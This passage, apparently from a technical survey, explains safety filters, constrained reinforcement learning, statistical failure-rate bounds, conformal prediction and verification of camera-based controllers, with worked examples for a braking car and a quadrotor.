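A filter does not need the whole safe set if it can establish at each step that the machine can still reach states known to be safe. A *predictive safety filter* searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the proposed action, satisfies all constraints and ends in a known safe set. Koller and colleagues use the same end condition in SafeMPC, but their planner also optimizes performance, which a filter leaves to the learned policy.

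Searching for a whole plan many times a second can take a lot of computation. A filter with a fixed backup policy runs one simulation instead. In model predictive shielding, which Bastani introduced, the filter simulates the proposed action for one step and the backup policy afterwards. If the simulated system safely reaches a small invariant set, the filter accepts the action. Otherwise, the backup policy takes over.

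For the car, the backup is full braking and the invariant set consists of the states in which the car is standing still. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 metres per second and the policy proposes to hold this speed for another 0.1 seconds. If the obstacle is 28 metres away, the filter accepts the proposal, because the car will still have 26 metres left and needs 25 to stop. If the obstacle is 26 metres away, the car would have only 24 metres left, so the filter applies the brakes instead.

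This check requires no grid, but its quality depends on the backup controller. Engineers usually write the backup by hand, often as a linear controller that works only near the target. The filter then rejects many actions from which a better backup could have recovered.

### A learned backup policy

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train the backup as well. Their main test is a simulated quadrotor with ten state variables that must fly a fast vertical loop below a ceiling. The method, PS2-RL, has five steps:

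1. **Certify a small base set.** A linear controller makes the quadrotor hover at a height of 2 metres. The base set is an ellipsoid of states around this hover, which reaches up to 2.49 metres, well below the ceiling at 3 metres. Inside it, the controller stays within the motor limits. The theorem guarantees that such an ellipsoid is invariant if it is small enough for the linear approximation to hold.
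2. **Train a backup policy.** A network with two hidden layers of 128 units learns by RL to bring the quadrotor into the base set. It receives γᴺ for arriving safely after N steps and nothing otherwise. With γ = 0.99, arriving after 50 steps earns 0.61 and after 100 steps 0.37, so the network learns to recover quickly.
3. **Roll out the backup.** Fifty times a second, the filter simulates what would happen over the next two seconds if the backup took over now. It records the distance to the ceiling along the way and how far inside the base set the quadrotor ends up.
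4. **Correct the action.** The filter finds the action closest to the policy's proposal that does not reduce any of these margins too quickly.
5. **Train the task policy through the filter.** The filter's output is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a change in the proposal would affect the action that the quadrotor actually takes.

The fourth step applies the barrier inequality from the previous section to the simulated run. Write the dynamics as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. Let x_T be the state at the end of the run, h(x_T) its margin inside the base set, and Ψ the matrix of changes in x_T per unit change in the current state. The action must satisfy

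∇h(x_T) · Ψ (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α h(x_T)

A similar condition applies to the ceiling at each point of the run. The simulation fixes everything in these inequalities except u, and u enters linearly, so finding the closest permitted action is a standard problem that can be solved quickly. For the quadrotor, the problem has four control inputs and 110 inequalities, including the motor limits. One decision takes 0.62 milliseconds on a graphics processor.

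For the car, the smallest distance from the obstacle under full braking is b = distance − s²/16, and with α = 4 per second the inequality limits acceleration to 8(4b/s − 1). At 20 metres per second and 30 metres from the obstacle, the limit is zero, so the car may coast but not accelerate. At the same speed, it must brake at half strength at 27.5 metres and at full strength at 25 metres. A filter that switches between two policies would do nothing until the last moment and then brake fully.

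### Why the backup needs no certificate

A learned Lyapunov function must satisfy its conditions at every state in a region, so a verifier has to check all of them. PS2-RL relies on the backup only in states where a simulation has just shown that it works. If the dynamics are known and both they and the backup are deterministic, the real system would behave exactly as simulated. A badly trained backup fails in more simulations, so the filter accepts fewer states, but bad training does not make the filter accept a state from which the backup fails.

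The set of accepted states is also invariant. If the backup can reach the base set within two seconds from some state, then after following it for one step the system can still reach the base set in the time that remains. Once there, the hover controller keeps it inside. The backup's action therefore always satisfies the inequalities, so the filter has at least one allowed action at every step. Yun and colleagues prove that this filter keeps any policy safe, even an untrained one, if the system starts in an accepted state. To guarantee safety between control steps, the proof also assumes smooth dynamics and a fast enough control rate.

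### The quadrotor under a ceiling

The quadrotor had to follow a loop that reached 3.5 metres, half a metre above the ceiling, so tracking it perfectly would be unsafe. Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten random seeds and tested each result on 1,000 episodes of about two seconds. The position errors in the table are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

| Method | Safe episodes | Position error |
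|---|---|---|
| PS2-RL with learned backup | 100% | 0.59 m |
| PS2-RL with analytic (hand-written) backup | 100% | 1.34 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 1.99 m |
| Filter with a hand-derived barrier condition | 100% | 3.71 m |
| Large penalty for violations | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| CPO | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| Small penalty for violations | 47.3% | 1.00 m |

CPO and SAC-Lagrangian constrain the average cost during training and do not filter actions. The learned backup accounts for much of PS2-RL's lead. It could recover from 84% of the test states near the quadrotor's path, compared with 60% for the analytic backup. Just below the ceiling, the figures were 69% and 36%. With the analytic backup, PS2-RL tracked the loop less closely than the policy trained with a large penalty. That policy broke the limit in only about one episode in a thousand, and never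 by more than 4 millimetres, but it had no guarantee.

Yun and colleagues then removed the filter from the PS2-RL policy that tracked best. The policy crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes, so safety fell from 100% to 0%. It had learned to rely on the filter's corrections to stay below the ceiling. Adding the filter to a policy trained without it also gave 100% safety, but training through the filter reduced the tracking errors by 41 to 45%.

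A smaller test compared the method with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For a vehicle with three state variables travelling at 5 metres per second, a backup with three seconds to recover covered 98% of the largest possible safe set. The computation needed for the simulation and its sensitivities grows with the cube of the number of state variables, so going from ten to twenty variables takes about eight times as much computation. The same increase would make a reachability grid with 100 points per axis 10²⁰ times larger.

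The filter uses the same equations as the simulated quadrotor, so the experiments do not test the assumption that the model is accurate. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and real hardware to future work.

### A GP model behind the filter

Goodall and Belardinelli drop the assumption of known dynamics. Their shield combines a GP model with a deep policy. The policy has two hidden layers and learns from short simulated runs inside the GP model. The backup controller is linear and has a known invariant set.

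Before each action, the shield predicts one step under the policy and then up to N steps under the backup. The prediction starts from the measured state, whose uncertainty is the known sensor noise. A GP turns an uncertain input into a distribution that is generally not Gaussian, so the method calculates that distribution's mean and covariance exactly and treats it as Gaussian. This gives an ellipsoid of likely states for each step. The shield accepts the action if every ellipsoid lies in the safe set and the last one lies in the invariant set.

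The shield divides the permitted chance of failure among the steps. With 1,000 steps and a chance of εₜ = 0.0001 at each, the run is safe with probability at least 90%. Sampling would be slower at such small probabilities, because showing with 99% confidence that the chance of failure is below 0.0001 would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries for every action. The analytic method is faster but still slow. In a timing test for the pole on a cart with 1,000 measurements, it took 6.5 seconds to check a 100-step recovery, while sampling took 116 seconds with 5,000 samples.

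The theorem assumes that the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous, that the GP's error estimates are valid, and that the predicted distributions are close enough to Gaussian. Goodall and Belardinelli justify the assumption about error estimates with a bound on an RKHS norm, which again has to be known. The ellipsoids extend z standard deviations, where z depends only on εₜ, and do not include the confidence multiplier β.

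Another problem is that z comes from the normal distribution of a single variable. For εₜ = 0.0001 this gives z = 3.7, which is the right distance from one flat wall. But in the argument, the ellipsoid is assumed to contain the whole state with probability 1 − εₜ, and a Gaussian with 11 variables falls outside an ellipsoid of this size about 24% of the time. A strict proof for a safe set with several walls and a recovery of many steps would have to divide εₜ among all the walls and steps.

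The authors tested the Gaussian assumption by sampling. It mostly held for the pole on a cart, but in tasks where a point had to move around obstacles, the samples failed the test at every step from the twelfth onwards.

The experiments covered ten tasks with five seeds each: two with a pole on a cart, one with a car on a hill, four with obstacles, two with speed limits on a road, and one with a simulated hopping robot with 11 observed variables. By the end of training, the shielded policy was safe in every test run. Among methods that were always safe, it had the best or joint best reward in seven tasks, although two of its competitors used the exact dynamics. Some violations occurred early in training, before the GP had become accurate, so the guarantee does not cover the period when a robot learning on its own hardware would need it most.

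### What the guarantee depends on

A recovery that works in simulation can fail on the real system if the model is wrong. Suppose the filter assumes that the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second, but worn brakes manage only 7. The filter lets the car get within 25 metres of an obstacle at 20 metres per second, and the car hits it at about 7 metres per second. Small errors also build up over a long recovery unless the backup corrects them, as the plans in SafeMPC do. An engineer can widen the safety margin to cover the total error, but only with a proven bound on the error of each step. A GP provides such a bound if its assumptions hold.

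The simulation also has to start from the right state. If the car's true speed is 20.5 metres per second and its sensor shows 20, its stopping distance is 1.3 metres longer than the filter assumes. If the sensor error has a known limit, the margin can include it in the same way. If the sensors do not measure a variable, such as the grip of the road, the guarantee holds only if the filter allows for every value that variable could have.

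Someone must also define what counts as unsafe, writing each constraint as a formula in the state variables. In the quadrotor test, Yun and colleagues set a constraint only for the ceiling, so an episode in which the quadrotor flew below ground level would have counted as safe. The filter can also handle several constraints. In a further test with the ceiling and two side walls, all episodes were again safe, and a decision took 0.82 milliseconds.

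Finally, the system has to start in a state from which the backup can recover. Yun and colleagues simulated the backup from each candidate starting state and discarded those from which it failed. Outside the accepted set, there may be no action that satisfies the inequalities, and the theorem gives no guarantee. A system can also leave the accepted set after a safe start if the situation changes. If a pedestrian steps onto the road 15 metres ahead of a car that needs 25 metres to stop, the filter can brake but cannot stop the car in time. Goodall and Belardinelli note that their method can handle moving obstacles if the obstacles' dynamics are known, but that learning those dynamics is an open challenge.

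### How filters make policies overcautious

A filter rejects every action from which it cannot prove a recovery, including many safe ones. In the extreme case, the hopping robot's linear backup could stabilise it only close to a standing position, so the shield intervened at every step. The robot earned exactly 1,000 points, the full bonus for staying upright for 1,000 steps, and nothing for moving forward. Its perfect safety record was due entirely to the backup, because the deep policy never had control.

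Shielding can also lose much of the reward when the policy does get to act. In one cart-pole task, the cart earned reward for moving at a set speed. The GP shield reached 31 points, while CPO reached 152 with 98% of runs safe. Part of the loss came from the linear backup and part from uncertainty about the dynamics. Dynamic model predictive shielding, which was given the exact dynamics, reached 65.

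A longer recovery time can let the backup return from more states, but each extra step adds computation and, if the model is uncertain, widens the range of predicted states. The form of the constraint also affects performance. In the quadrotor test, the hand-derived barrier condition could correct only thrust, although a quadrotor needs both thrust and rotation to turn away from a ceiling quickly. This filter was always safe, but its position error was six times that of PS2-RL.

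Filters can also slow down learning. Akametalu and colleagues explain that a policy trained only for performance has no information about where the unsafe states are and may keep steering towards them. Control then switches back and forth at the edge of the safe set, and the machine can shake or stall. Frequent corrections also distort what many RL algorithms learn, because these algorithms assume that the machine carried out the action they chose. Akametalu and colleagues therefore include the safety value in the learning objective, so that the policy can learn to turn away before the filter has to act.

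## Guarantees about average cost and failure rates

A safety filter needs a model of the dynamics and a working backup policy. An engineer with neither can still get two weaker kinds of guarantee, both of which apply to policy networks of any size. Constrained training limits the average cost of a policy's runs, and testing puts an upper bound on how often the finished policy fails.

### Training under a cost limit

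In a *constrained decision process*, the system receives a reward at each step for doing its task and a cost for unsafe behaviour, such as 1 for every step that a robot spends in a forbidden area. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among policies π whose expected total cost J(π) is at most a limit D. Both totals usually discount the future by multiplying a reward or cost t steps ahead by γᵗ, with γ slightly below 1.

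ActSafe and SOOPER have GP proofs for a limit of this kind, but they need a dynamics model. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method, CPO, that doesn't need one. CPO improves the policy in small steps. Before each step, it predicts the new policy's cost from runs of the old one. It takes the states that the old policy visited and estimates how the new policy's actions there would change the future cost. This ignores the other states that the new policy will visit. For example, a car that learns to brake later will get closer to obstacles than it ever did before.

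The error stays small if the policy changes little. Let r be the most that the two policies' action probabilities may differ, measured by their average KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions). Achiam and colleagues prove that after each exact update

J(new policy) ≤ D + γ A √(2r) / (1 − γ)²

A is the largest difference, over all states, between the expected future cost when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy chooses all later ones, and the expected future cost when the old policy chooses every action.

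The theorem explains why small steps help, but its bound is seldom useful, partly because the extra term can be very large. With γ = 0.99, r = 0.01 and A = 0.1, it is 140. If each step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted total above 100, so the bound adds no information in this case. Reducing the extra term to 1 would require an r about 20,000 times smaller. An engineer also can't measure A from sampled runs, because it is a maximum over all states.

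Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that always keeps J(π) within D, as long as it is within D for the first policy. CPO does not use this update because its steps would be too small to be practical.

### What the practical algorithm changes

Even the looser bound assumes that CPO solves each update exactly, with exact expectations. The algorithm that people run departs from this in several places:

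1. It estimates the current cost and the gradients from a batch of sampled runs. If the policy has an accident in one run out of 1,000, a batch of 100 runs contains no accident about 90% of the time.
2. It replaces the cost constraint with a linear approximation in the network's weights, and the limit on policy change with a quadratic one.
3. It solves the resulting problem approximately, because the matrix involved is too large to invert.
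4. It shortens the step until the constraints hold, but it checks them with the same sampled estimates.
5. If the policy already exceeds the limit and no permitted step can correct this, CPO stops pursuing reward and takes a step that only reduces cost. The policy may remain over the limit for several updates.

To compensate, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin to the cost, based on a learned prediction of whether the robot will soon enter an unsafe state. In their tests, the margin offset almost all of the approximation error, though no theorem guarantees this.

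CPO is attractive despite these gaps because, in experiments, it trained policies for simulated robots, including a humanoid with 102 state variables, and kept the cost close to its limit during training.

Later results are less favourable. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) tested CPO's final policies on three simulated walking and running robots, with 100 runs for each. The average cost was 11.3 below the limit on one robot, but 3.9 and 6.2 above it on the other two. The worst run exceeded the limit by 68.6. On the quadrotor from the previous section, CPO was safe in only 70% of episodes.

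### Putting a price on cost

*Lagrangian* methods are simpler. They give cost a price λ and train the policy to maximise

(expected reward) − λ (J(π) − D)

After each update, λ changes by a small multiple of J(π) − D, so it rises if the policy is over the limit and falls if it is under, though never below zero. λ is adjusted during training because a good fixed value is hard to guess. In one of Achiam and colleagues' tasks, a four-legged robot trained with a fixed penalty of 1 had very high costs, and with a fixed penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

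λ takes time to adjust. Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's cost is 75, and each update raises λ by 0.01 times the excess. Then λ rises by 0.5 per update, and if λ must rise by 5 before the policy's behaviour changes, the robot exceeds the limit for ten updates. A policy can also become unsafe late in training. The four-legged robot roughly met its limit until it learned to run, after about 350 updates, and then its cost rose faster than λ could adjust. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns readers not to confuse Lagrangian training with a hard safety filter.

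If training converges to an optimal policy and Lagrange multiplier, the final policy meets the limit. But Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, point out that there is no such guarantee when the policy is a neural network. Lagrangian methods can still do better than CPO in practice. A Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used RL algorithm, had an average cost below the limit on all three robots above, and its worst run exceeded the limit by only 7.7.

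### Rare disasters within an average limit

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still behave very badly now and then. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that has a cost of 0 in 90 runs out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a limit of 25, but one run in ten has a cost of four times the limit. *BCPPO* (2026) shows more generally that a policy with zero cost in 95% of runs and a cost of L in the rest meets a limit of D whenever 0.05 L ≤ D. With D = 25, L can be as high as 500.

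Lagrangian training does not prevent a policy from concentrating all its cost in a few terrible runs. The multiplier λ responds only to the average cost, so two policies with the same average lead to the same λ, however their costs are spread across runs.

Tetteh and Fleming measured these bad runs for five standard algorithms. In the task below, a simulated robot has to reach goals among hazards. The cost is essentially the number of steps, out of 1,000, that the robot spends in a hazard, and the limit is 25. For each trained policy, they ran 100 test episodes and averaged the cost of the worst ten.

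| Algorithm | Reward | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |

Only CPO kept its average cost within the limit, but it earned very little reward, and its worst runs still had costs more than five times the limit. On two harder tasks, the worst 10% of runs had costs between 10 and 18 times the limit.

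Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of methods that constrain the bad runs directly or impose stricter constraints in some other way. None of them worked in the navigation tasks with hazards, where the reward fell to nearly zero while the worst runs still had a cost of at least about 130. The same idea worked on running robots with a speed limit. Differences between the tasks seem to explain this. A running robot can often be both fast enough and safe, so training has good examples to reinforce, whereas safe runs with a high reward were rare in the navigation tasks.

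*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to limit the probability that the cost exceeds D, instead of the average cost. By Cantelli's inequality, a cost with variance V exceeds its mean by t or more with probability at most V/(V + t²). In the example with ten bad runs in 100, V is 900 and D is 15 above the mean, so the bound is 80%, while the true probability is 10%. A constraint based on this inequality would therefore reject many acceptable policies.

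Some recent methods achieve low failure rates, though not necessarily zero. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of episodes (one in 200) broke the limit in two of four navigation tasks, with rewards close to the best of the other methods.

If the cost is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a safe one, J(π) is the failure rate when there is no discounting. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be almost impossible to enforce during training, since most batches would contain no failures. To check such a rate, one has to stop changing the policy and test it.

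### Runs without a failure

Suppose a fixed policy fails with probability p in each run, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. We can reject every value of p for which this chance is below 5%. The largest value that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because ln 0.05 is about −3. So 10,000 runs without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. For 99% confidence the limit is 4.6/n. A single failure does not make the test worthless: with one failure the 95% limit is 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n.

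The calculation doesn't use the equations of motion, the network or the number of state variables, so 10,000 runs with the same outcomes give the same limit for a pendulum as for the race car with its 45-number observation.

Very low failure rates are impractical to demonstrate by testing alone. Certification standards for large aircraft allow catastrophic failures at a rate of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Showing this by testing would take 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Ten thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 34 years. A fast simulator could shorten the test, but the result would apply to the simulator rather than the real aircraft.

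Sampling can also be combined with the network verifiers described earlier. PT-LiRPA, a method from Marzari and colleagues, does this to bound the probability that a policy chooses an unsafe action somewhere in a set of inputs. Sampling makes the verification faster but no longer certain, and so far the method covers only single decisions, not whole runs.

### Reusing the runs that shaped the design

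The 3/n rule requires test runs that weren't used to choose the policy. If an engineer tests 1,000 policies on the same 10,000 runs and keeps one that never failed, that policy may have passed by chance. Allowing for all 1,000 candidates raises the limit on the failure rate from 3/n to 9.9/n, or about 1 in 1,000. This correction doesn't work for training, which chooses among infinitely many policies, but two other methods do.

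*Scenario optimisation* works when the design has few adjustable parameters and the problem is convex, which means roughly that it has no separate local optima. Suppose an engineer has to choose a car's following distance. She records the distance needed in each of N random situations and picks the largest. Only one situation determined her choice, so the others work much like fresh tests, and the chance that more than a fraction ε of new situations need a longer distance is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This is the formula from the previous calculation. With m parameters, up to m situations can determine the choice, and the chance rises to

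Σ (from i = 0 to m − 1) of C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i situations out of N. For 10,000 situations and 95% confidence, ε is 0.03% with one parameter, 0.16% with ten and 1.2% with 100.

Training a policy network is not a convex problem, so *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026) applies the theorem to the simpler problem of fitting linear functions. The method first trains a policy by PPO from images, along with a second network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers. It then samples 1,000 runs and fits two linear functions of these numbers, one marking a strict safe region and the other a looser one. Finally, the policy trains further from starting points that lead to states between the two, whose safety is in doubt.

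The result is a lower and an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe run, with a nominal confidence of 99.9%. For a simulated four-legged robot the range narrowed from 11–41% to 9–18%, and for a pole on a cart from 21–48% to 10–15%. The same amount of extra training with plain PPO left the ranges at 20–45% and 21–43%. The improvement is clear, but with an upper limit of 18%, more than one in six of the robot's runs could still be unsafe.

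The figures may also be too optimistic, because Prashant and Easwaran compute them from a simplified formula. With one parameter and no unsafe runs, this formula gives a failure rate of exactly zero, even after very few runs. The theorem it is meant to simplify gives 0.7% for 1,000 runs.

*PAC-Bayes bounds* do cover networks and non-convex training. Before seeing any data, the engineer chooses a probability distribution P over the weights, for example a normal distribution around their starting values. Training produces another distribution Q, and the controller draws its weights from Q. If every policy that Q can produce succeeds in all n training runs, then with probability at least 1 − δ the failure rate in new runs is at most

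(KL(Q, P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

KL(Q, P) is the KL divergence again, now between distributions over weights. If training shifts every weight by one standard deviation and leaves the spread unchanged, each weight adds ½ to the divergence. For the small pendulum network with 1,185 weights, 10,000 training runs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6%. For ActSafe's policies with 750,000 weights, it would be far above 100%, and bringing it down to 1% would take about 38 million runs. An engineer can lower the limit by using earlier data to choose P, so that training moves Q less far from P. The bound applies to the randomised policy, so a single set of weights drawn from Q could do worse.

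### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a model's past errors to set an error band for its next prediction. It works with any model that predicts a run, such as a neural network model of the dynamics. The method records the model's largest error in each of n fresh runs and sorts these errors by size. If the next run is *exchangeable* with the others, meaning that every ordering of the runs is equally likely, its largest error is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking. With n = 999, that error is therefore no larger than the 990th smallest recorded error with probability at least 99%.

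Conformal prediction looks like a replacement for the GP's error bound that needs no RKHS norm or kernel. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses it this way in a method called ReCORS. ReCORS trains a neural network model of unknown dynamics, puts conformal bands around its predictions, and uses reachability analysis to check whether the system is likely to stay in its safe set for a fixed number of steps. Another network approximates the width of the bands, so the safety check can be included in the objective PPO uses to train the policy.

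But the probability is an average over runs like the recorded ones, so a conformal band, unlike a valid GP error bound, may fail once the policy changes. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) therefore widens the band after each update. If the update changes the policy's action by at most Δ in any state, and this can shift the trajectory by at most K Δ, then widening the band by K Δ is enough. With K = 10, a band of 0.5 metres and a change of 0.02, the new band is 0.7 metres. The engineer has to know K, which is a Lipschitz constant of the trajectory with respect to the policy.

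For a fixed policy, one can apply the method to the closed loop itself. *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets* (2025) scores complete runs of a neural network controller by whether they reach their target without hitting an obstacle. The starting states and disturbances are independent random draws, so the runs are exchangeable.

The method can also set the threshold for a run-time filter. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) applies it to a robot that must not spill a bottle. A learned model predicts the risk of a spill for each short sequence of actions, and a fallback controller takes over when the risk is too high. The threshold is set using sequences that caused spills, so that at most a share α of such sequences should get through. If α is 5% and one proposed sequence in 100 would cause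 a spill, the filter should accept a spill at most about once in 2,000 proposals. Calibrating the filter requires many real spills, which is acceptable here because a spilled bottle does little harm.

The online version that Zhang and colleagues use for tuning a controller does not assume exchangeability. It adjusts the band after every trial, based on how reliable its past decisions were. The share of unsafe trials is certain to stay within the chosen limit if measurements are exact, and stays within it with a chosen probability if they are noisy. A limit of 10% allows five unsafe trials in 50, so the method suits machines that can survive unsafe trials.

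### Conditions outside the test

These formulas depend on the number of runs, the number of failures and the confidence required, but not on the number of state variables. If the same runs shaped the design, the formulas also depend on the number of parameters or on how far training moved the weights. All of them assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. This assumption is the most likely to fail, although Prashant and Easwaran call it trivial.

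A car that always drives into road closures can pass a long test if closures are rare. If one test trip in 10,000 includes a closure, a test of 10,000 trips has a 37% chance of containing none, and the car may then pass with an upper limit of 0.03% on its failure rate. On a route where 1% of trips meet a closure, it would fail on 1% of trips, more than 30 times that limit. A good overall result also guarantees less about each situation separately. A situation that makes up 1% of 10,000 safe runs occurred only 100 times, so the limit for that situation alone is 3%.

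Waymo's driverless taxis are a real example. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports the company's claim that its cars, over their driverless miles, have had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, Waymo's cars had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix, against a human benchmark of 1.98. Over 68.6 million miles that is about 40 crashes, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.4 and 0.8, which suggests that the difference is not due to chance. The reduction in Phoenix was about 70%, so the figure also depends on where the cars drive.

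On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere.

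The ban is consistent with the crash statistics. Waymo said that the construction zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not count as failures in an analysis of injury crashes. For the workers behind the barriers, the relevant number is how often cars enter closures, and we can learn very little about that from total mileage. To show with 95% confidence that its cars enter fewer than one in 1,000 of the closures they encounter, Waymo would need about 3,000 encounters in which no car entered.

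It would also have to start counting again after each relevant change to the software, because miles driven before a fix cannot show whether the fix worked. The problem was already known. Potter describes more than a dozen earlier incursions into closed work zones, a pause in freeway rides in May and a recall report in June. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* adds that the November incidents happened after Waymo had taken corrective action.

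Even for crashes, the 68.6 million miles in Phoenix leave the rates of the rarest events uncertain. If one kind of accident had never happened in that distance, its rate could still be as high as 4.4 per 100 million miles.

### Aviation guidance on reinforcement learning

Aviation regulators have only begun to deal with learned policies of this kind. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that the specifications cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave reinforcement learning to a later extension. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed and that EASA had not yet published its responses.

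Reinforcement learning does appear in a separate concept paper, which gives non-binding technical guidance. EASA (2026) released the proposed third issue of that paper in June and invited comments until August 12. The new issue extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. A deep policy that flies an aircraft without a pilot could fall under both.

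In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) described the evidence it expects for AI systems in general. An applicant must declare the system's operating conditions and show that it works safely and reliably within them, including in abnormal and edge cases. After approval, someone must monitor the system for declining performance and for data that drift from those used in development. These requirements address the weak point of statistical testing by tying the evidence to stated conditions and checking whether those conditions still hold. EASA also insists that AI must not lower the level of safety expected in aviation. For a function whose failure would be catastrophic, flight tests of the policy alone could never supply enough hours to demonstrate that level.

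## Policies that act from images or text

A safety proof needs a state, a model of how that state changes, and a written definition of "unsafe". Unlimited computing power would let a verifier check a fine grid over all twelve state variables of a quadrotor, but it would not provide any of these three requirements. For the pendulum, the state is two numbers, the model is an equation, and the definition of "unsafe" is a limit on the angle. A policy that steers by camera receives pixels instead of the state. For a chatbot, the state would have to include what its reader believes and plans to do, and no known equation describes how these change.

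*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes formal verification as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to be proved. The environment is easiest to model for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) explains that the correctness of such software is defined relative to a fixed and known machine model, whereas robots act in surroundings that their designers only partly know.

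### Pixel changes and changes in the scene

A greyscale image of 128 by 128 pixels consists of 16,384 numbers. Nearly all such lists of numbers look like static, and a policy's response to static does not matter. A useful proof must cover the images that the camera could record in each state, in every kind of light and weather. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, no established method describes this set of images mathematically.

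Verifiers often prove the easier claim that a policy's decision stays the same however the pixels of one recorded image change within a small limit. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the limit is 0.01 per pixel. If the camera turns by the width of one pixel, the edge of a white line (0.9) on a dark road (0.3) shifts, and the pixels along it change by 0.6, which is 60 times the limit. The proof then no longer applies, although the scene has hardly changed. A pedestrian who steps into view changes many more pixels.

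A decision that stays the same when the image changes slightly may also be wrong. If the network fails to detect a pedestrian in the recorded image, a verifier may be able to prove that it misses the same pedestrian in every slightly altered copy.

Sometimes the image lacks information the policy needs. A street can look the same whether or not a child is standing behind a parked van, so the policy's action has to be safe in both cases.

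### A generator in place of the camera

One remedy replaces the camera with a neural network G that generates an image from the state x and a few *latent* variables z, which account for other influences on the image, such as lighting. The action is π(G(x, z)), where π is the policy. Together, G and π form one network with few inputs, so verifiers for ordinary closed loops can handle it.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) used this method to verify the closed loop of an aircraft that taxis by camera. If the state is the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line, and G has two latent variables, the verifier has to cover four inputs instead of 16,384.

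*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) joins several control steps into one larger network, which avoids some of the error from enclosing the states in a new box after every step. In the earlier example of a square that rotates by 45 degrees per step, the boxes grew 16-fold in eight steps. A verifier that treats the eight rotations as one network can show with linear bounds that the square returns to where it started. The drawback is that the verifier must handle a larger network. The paper applies the method to an emergency braking system and describes this as the first attempt at reachability analysis for a closed loop with convolutional and transformer layers, which are common in modern vision systems.

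*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) reduces the verification work by sampling the starting states while still covering every latent input. If a verifier proves that the system stays safe from each of 3,000 randomly drawn starting states, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 such states could lead to an accident under any of the generator's conditions.

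These proofs apply only to the images that G can produce. G is a learned model, so it needs an error bound just as a learned dynamics model does, and nobody has proven one for a model of how a street looks.

### A limit on the perception error

Engineers can also split the policy into a network that estimates the state from the image and a controller that acts on the estimate. If the estimate is never wrong by more than E, they can verify the controller without images by treating the error as a disturbance.

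In the earlier system x′ = x + u, suppose the policy is u = −0.5(x + e), where e is a perception error of size at most E. Each step halves x and adds at most 0.5E, so x ends up within about E of its target. In the earlier braking example, a speed error of 0.5 metres per second added 1.3 metres to the stopping distance. If the estimated distance may also be wrong by 2 metres, the car must brake at 28.3 metres instead of 25.

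E is hard to justify. Measuring errors on test images gives only a statistical limit for similar images. Perception errors can also be much larger than a few metres. If the network fails to detect an obstacle, it may estimate the distance to the next object down the road instead, and no useful safety margin covers such an error.

### Robots that follow instructions

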